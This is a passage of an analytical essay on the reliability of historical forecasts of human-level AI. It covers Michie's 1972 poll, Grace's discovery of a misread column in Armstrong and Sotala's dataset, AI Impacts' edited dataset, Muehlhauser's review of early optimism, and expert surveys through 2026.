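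The loss matters most for the early decades. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), a post for AI Impacts, Grace counts 63 respondents to Michie's poll and only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the dataset. If each answer had counted separately, the poll's answers would have outnumbered those other forecasts by nearly six to one.

The dataset also seems to include Michie's poll twice. Grace concluded that another entry from the period, credited to Firschein and Coles, was an accidental duplicate, since Firschein and colleagues had reprinted Michie's results. One extra entry among 95 has little effect overall, but only thirteen entries date from before 1980, and these are two of them. Fifty years is one of the two readings of Michie's median, so the two entries may also have contributed to one of the few differences Armstrong noticed between the groups, a small rise at fifty years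 that appeared only among the "experts".

Counting a poll as one statement also mixes two kinds of evidence. Another commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people are more likely to talk publicly about AI timelines if they think the timelines are short. This bias matters less in a poll. Sotala examined it in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted for him. He sorted the other forecasts into Michie's answer categories, so that anything from 15 to just under 35 years counted as "20 years", and found that Michie's respondents were clearly more pessimistic. He called this a single data point, and it compares one year's answers with forecasts from six decades. Still, the result suggests that counting a poll as one statement gave the least weight to the evidence this bias affects least.

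### The misread column

Sotala had recorded how each forecaster arrived at their forecast, using categories that included causal models, philosophical arguments, "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Its "expert authority" column had 62 entries marked and 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala told her that the analysis must have used this column to separate experts from non-experts, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on a mistake.

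"Expert authority" describes the basis of a forecast. As far as Grace could tell, it covered experts who gave a date from intuition alone and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who justified a date with a model or an argument was therefore grouped with most of the non-experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because each had several entries and only some of them rested on "expert authority". Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who work on AGI, counted as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert.

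People who appeared under both labels made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace found about ten entries that were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise. The labels therefore overlapped a good deal, but she did not think they overlapped enough for the result to show much about experts.

In the online discussion of November 2012, one participant came close to identifying the problem. They remembered that many of the non-experts had based their forecasts on what experts were saying, and thought the comparison might be misleading. The reply was that this participant had probably seen more of the data, and the discussion of the point ended there. The error may have been harder to notice because the result was what the theory had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect.

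Grace did not have time to label every forecaster properly and repeat the analysis. Armstrong instead supplied new figures that divide the forecasters into four groups. The figures use the edited dataset from AI Impacts, which leaves out surveys and duplicates.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
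| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, or 58 in all. If those numbers are right, the 13% for "others" is one forecast out of eight.

The same numbers allow a rough version of the comparison that Armstrong and Sotala meant to make. Among AI and AGI researchers together, 13 of 35 forecasts (37%) are 10 to 25 years ahead, against 8 of 23 (35%) among futurists and others. So the original claim may be true, at least for this range, although the paper's evidence doesn't support it. The gap is bigger between the groups most excited about AGI and everyone else. Half of the forecasts by AGI researchers and futurists are in this range, compared with 23% of those by AI researchers and others. With so few forecasts, some of that gap could be chance.

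Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly favored 10 to 25 years. But the cluster looks weaker than it did in 2012, when 36% of the forecasts fell within a ten-year range. The same share now fills a fifteen-year range, though the dating rules and some of the entries also changed. AI researchers probably made six forecasts of 10 to 25 years and five of more than 75, which is hardly a clear preference. The error does not affect the lifespan test or the overall spread of the 95 forecasts, because neither depended on the misread column.

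### The claim in later writing

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in a 2014 paper, before Grace found the error. They wrote that there was no evidence that expert forecasts differed from those of non-experts, and gave standard deviations of 26 and 27 years for the two groups. They were summarizing the 2012 analysis of the same 95 forecasts, so the paper was not independent support. In a footnote, they allowed that experts who publish forecasts may differ from the mainstream of their field, and cited Michie's poll as the one piece of evidence.

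Most of that paper is case studies of famous predictions, and these case studies do not use the column. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop should have been much more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, but Dreyfus was right about far more. This is a better reason to doubt AI experts than the spreadsheet provided, but it compares only one group of experts with one outsider, both included because they are famous.

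The abstract of the 2012 paper still circulates with the claim that expert forecasts are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". It appears, for example, in an undated online listing, *How we’re predicting AI—or failing to*. Grace's correction is a separate post on the AI Impacts website, so people who read only the abstract are unlikely to see it.

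## AI Impacts and Muehlhauser on whether early experts were too optimistic

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which people often cite as a reason to distrust today's forecasts. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, tested this reputation mainly with numerical data. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined what the early researchers had written.

### The edited dataset

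AI Impacts cut the 95 dated forecasts in the MIRI dataset to 65. It removed survey results, because a survey median seemed too different from one person's forecast to list with it. It also removed duplicates, entries not really about general AI, entries from biased collections, and forecasts the same person had made less than ten years apart. It then added some forecasts the original collectors had missed.

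Armstrong had reduced each forecast to a single year, but AI Impacts recorded an "unlikely until" date, a "likely by" date, or both. The "unlikely until" date is the latest year in which the forecast implies human-level AI is still less likely than not. The "likely by" date is the earliest year by which the forecast implies it is more likely than not. A forecast that AI will arrive in about 2045 gives 2045 for both dates, while a forecast that it will not arrive by 2080 gives only an "unlikely until" date of 2080. The median "unlikely until" date was 2033 and the median "likely by" date was 2037, while Armstrong's rules gave 2030 for the same list.

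The "likely by" dates tend to be late, because they depend on which year the forecaster happened to discuss. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI by 2020 only whether it will arrive by 2060, they will say yes, and 2060 goes into the dataset. The averages are even less useful, because a single forecast from 2012, for the year 3012, raises the mean by about fifteen years, to 2067.

AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters into four groups. These are the results for forecasts since 2000:

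| Group | Forecasts | Median "likely by" date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, describes the sorting as quick and imprecise. Her colleague Paul Christiano did it mostly from his own knowledge of the people. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, though he probably knew some of them already.

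In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic. Selection, overconfidence and better knowledge of the problem could each produce such a gap. Grace considered whether the shape of each group's answers could distinguish these explanations, but concluded that all of them would produce much the same graph. Whatever the cause, the median prediction from a list of "experts" can shift by nearly two decades depending on how many AGI researchers are in it.

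### Forecasts before and after 2000

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports little difference between forecasts from before and after 2000 in how long people expected to wait for AI. If early forecasters had been much more optimistic, they should have expected shorter waits. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the length of the wait was only 0.13. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two groups, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small.

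The six forecasts from before 1980 are an exception, since all six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This assumes the forecasts were independent, but most came from a small circle of founders who knew one another.

The similarity between the other forecasts could be a bad sign, because people who learn from events ought to change their estimates as time passes. AI Impacts thought this objection was weaker than it sounds, because some reasonable beliefs lead to the same predicted wait no matter when the forecast is made. For example, suppose someone thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. They will always predict a 50% chance of it arriving within about thirty years, even if they aren't choosing their forecast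 to suit their career.

AI Impacts also drew the opposite conclusion from one of Armstrong and Sotala's findings. Armstrong and Sotala had found that forecasts whose dates had already passed looked like the collection as a whole, and inferred that newer forecasts had the same faults. But the forecasts that have already failed are mostly short ones. If they still resemble the whole collection, newer forecasters must have made fewer long forecasts than older ones did, so the old and new forecasts differ. However, the direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 found them alike, and with so little data it is hard to rely much on either argument.

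### Surveys and published statements

AI Impacts expected people who volunteer a forecast to be more excited about AI than people who merely answer a survey. To check, it compared survey medians with published statements by similar people. The AGI-09 median of 2040 was seven years later than the median for statements by AGI researchers. Bainbridge's median of 2085 was 23 years later than the figure for "others". Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed a range of scientists and writers in 2011 and 2012. The median from his AI researchers was eleven years later than that of comparable statements, while the median from his AGI researchers was two years earlier. Three other surveys, including Klein's and AI@50, were within the expected range. AI Impacts concluded that survey dates are typically about a decade later than those in published statements, and up to two decades later.

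This estimate is very rough. AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews as both surveys and statements, so they are on both sides of the comparison. The Bainbridge figure is also doubtful, because AI Impacts compared it with a median of 2062 for "others", but its table of groups gives that median as 2101, which would make Bainbridge's respondents sixteen years more optimistic than the statements. The "others" group has only six people, so its median could fall anywhere between the third and fourth answers, which may explain the two figures. But the "likely by" dates for statements tend to be late, so the true gap could be larger than it appears. Volunteers probably give earlier dates, but how much earlier can't be determined from these data.

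### Grace's case for Michie's respondents

This difference matters for the reputation of the early experts, which comes almost entirely from statements they volunteered. Grace argued in January 2015 that early experts look less optimistic in Michie's poll. Its median answer was fifty years away, while most later surveys had medians thirty to forty years away. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the poll's answers had not yet proved wrong. The poll's 63 respondents also far outnumber the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the original MIRI dataset (the edited version has six), so she wrote that if the two disagree, the volunteers are the outliers. She accepted that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the first years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, but thought they had soon moved to something like contemporary views.

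Michie's coarse scale weakens part of this argument because, as Grace allowed, some respondents who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If everyone chose the nearest option, the median respondent could have expected any wait of 35 years or more, and 35 is typical of later surveys. So the poll is poor evidence that researchers in 1972 were more cautious than their successors, but it still suggests that they were not much more optimistic.

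The 63 answers are also weaker evidence if Michie mostly asked people he knew, since they may have shared many opinions. But people close to machine intelligence were probably more hopeful about it than other computer scientists, so this selection would tend to help Grace's case.

The 27% who expected success within twenty years are harder to explain away. At AI@50, only 7% expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within twenty-five years. But the median among Kruel's interviewees, in AI Impacts' list of surveys, was 2035, so about half of them expected AI within roughly twenty-four years. By this measure, Michie's respondents were neither unusually optimistic nor unusually cautious. The 27% were still badly wrong, and there were enough of them that a journalist looking for a bold forecast could easily have found one.

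Being more optimistic than later experts is also different from being too optimistic. Grace compared how many years each group expected to wait, but an equal wait implies more confidence in 1972 than in 2012, because the later researchers had forty more years of progress to build on. In calendar years, Michie's median of 2014 or 2022 is earlier than the median in any of the later surveys. Grace makes a good case that researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year, but this does not show that their forecasts were sound.

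### Muehlhauser on the early forecasts

Muehlhauser, who had suggested this line of inquiry to Grace, wrote his own review in 2016 to help Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, think about AI timelines. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many famous forecasts to their original sources. He also considered whether the optimists would have convinced him at the time.

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some expected to figure out how the mind works within a few years. In the 1957 talk where he spoke of a "visible future", Herbert Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty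 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in science in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate some of this hype. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Simon went on to explain that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving certain unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that Simon meant human-level AI. This may be a little generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon separated what was technically possible from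 what would make economic sense, and he made no exceptions to his claim about technical possibility. But the context does show that he wasn't predicting a world without human workers.

There is stronger reason to doubt another famous quotation. In *Life* magazine in 1970, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the article's robot, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to roam the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

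Minsky recalled that he had really agreed with John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, or McCarthy expressing anything similar before 1977, so hindsight may have led them to remember their early views as more cautious than they were. Minsky was hopeful in the 1960s, but his 1961 statement that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" is much less specific than three to eight years.

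Some prominent researchers were also doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Most early AI papers did not mention timing, and Muehlhauser thought skeptics might have had less reason to write about it.

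This fits Grace's argument quite well, since Michie also polled people who had never published a forecast. But he polled them in 1972, near the end of the period that Muehlhauser considers the peak. By then the US government had cut funding for machine translation, and researchers had found that methods that worked on simple problems often failed on harder ones. We can't tell from the poll whether the quieter researchers had been cautious all along or had recently become so.

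### Expert systems and the 1980s

Muehlhauser found few experts discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. He thinks another wave of enthusiasm for AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers warned in 1984 that expectations were too high and might lead to an "AI winter".

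Muehlhauser called the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to genuine intelligence, but most of it was about how badly even simple programs worked. The edited dataset has only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations of trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. This supports Muehlhauser's view only weakly, because he found several forecasts that were missing from the collection.

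### Who made the 65 forecasts

According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, and futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them through mailing lists about transhumanism and the singularity, made 18. Kruel's interviews produced 23. Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, but that would bring the total to 75. The correct count is probably 19, because the three groups made 46 forecasts, which is 71% of 65.

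He suspected the collection was biased toward forecasts that were easy for the collectors to find. They worked with MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders was among the 1990s futurists. Collectors who knew more machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

This is also a problem for AI Impacts' comparisons. Kruel's interviews make up over a third of the edited dataset and a much larger share of the forecasts since 2000. Those forecasters were answering interview questions, so the "published statements" are partly a survey, and comparing them with surveys probably understates how much people who volunteer forecasts differ from everyone else.

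Muehlhauser called his own work incomplete and non-systematic, and he had not had time to read one of the most substantial histories of the field. He had often found that secondary sources misreported forecasts, and much of the dataset relied on such sources. He was unsure how he would have judged the early claims. He thought he might well have believed them after less than fifteen hours of study, mostly talking to optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty, especially if he had read Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique. But he was reading Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years had turned out.

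### Later surveys and current forecasts

Later surveys make Michie's respondents look even less unusual. The years in the table for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which AI Impacts ran among machine learning researchers, are from *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*.

| Survey | What the machine must do | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | show adult human intelligence | 2014 or 2022 | 42 or 50 |
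| AGI-09, 2009 | pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | do most human jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | the same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | the same | 2047 | 24 |

The Müller and Bostrom figure combines four groups. Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) gives a median of 2050 for one of them, the most-cited AI authors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040, but this is probably a copying error, because all three of its dates for that group match the dates for all four groups combined.

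Small differences between these surveys mean little, because the wording has such a large effect. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The medians were 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. These are between 69 and 104 years later than the medians for every *task*, although the two questions ought to have much the same answer. That gap is far larger than the difference between Michie's respondents and anyone else in the table.

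In 2015, Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median forecast had been getting later by about a year per year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, since anything sooner requires a clear path and anything later feels overconfident. The surveys fit this pattern up to 2016. If Michie's median is taken as 2022, the median date became 39 years later in the 44 years to 2016. By 2023 it had become 14 years earlier, and nearly all of that change happened in the final year of that period, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out.

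The most recent survey, from April and May 2026, is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065.

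The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the others because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, and the date halfway between the 50% and 75% years is about 2057. The experts may have been slow to take in recent progress. They expected AI systems to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

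Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median forecast of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who had joined the project's open forecasting exercise for 2025. These people were interested enough to take part, so a selection effect is likely.

In November 2026 the project's own researchers went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, mainly because they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at one leading laboratory. Their forecast is a published statement by six people who work together, not a survey, and they made it partly to argue for a pause in AI development.

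It does show how far expectations have moved, and it could change how we judge Michie's respondents. Those who said fifty years in 1972 will have been six years too early if human-level AI arrives in 2028, and 35 years too early if it arrives in 2057.
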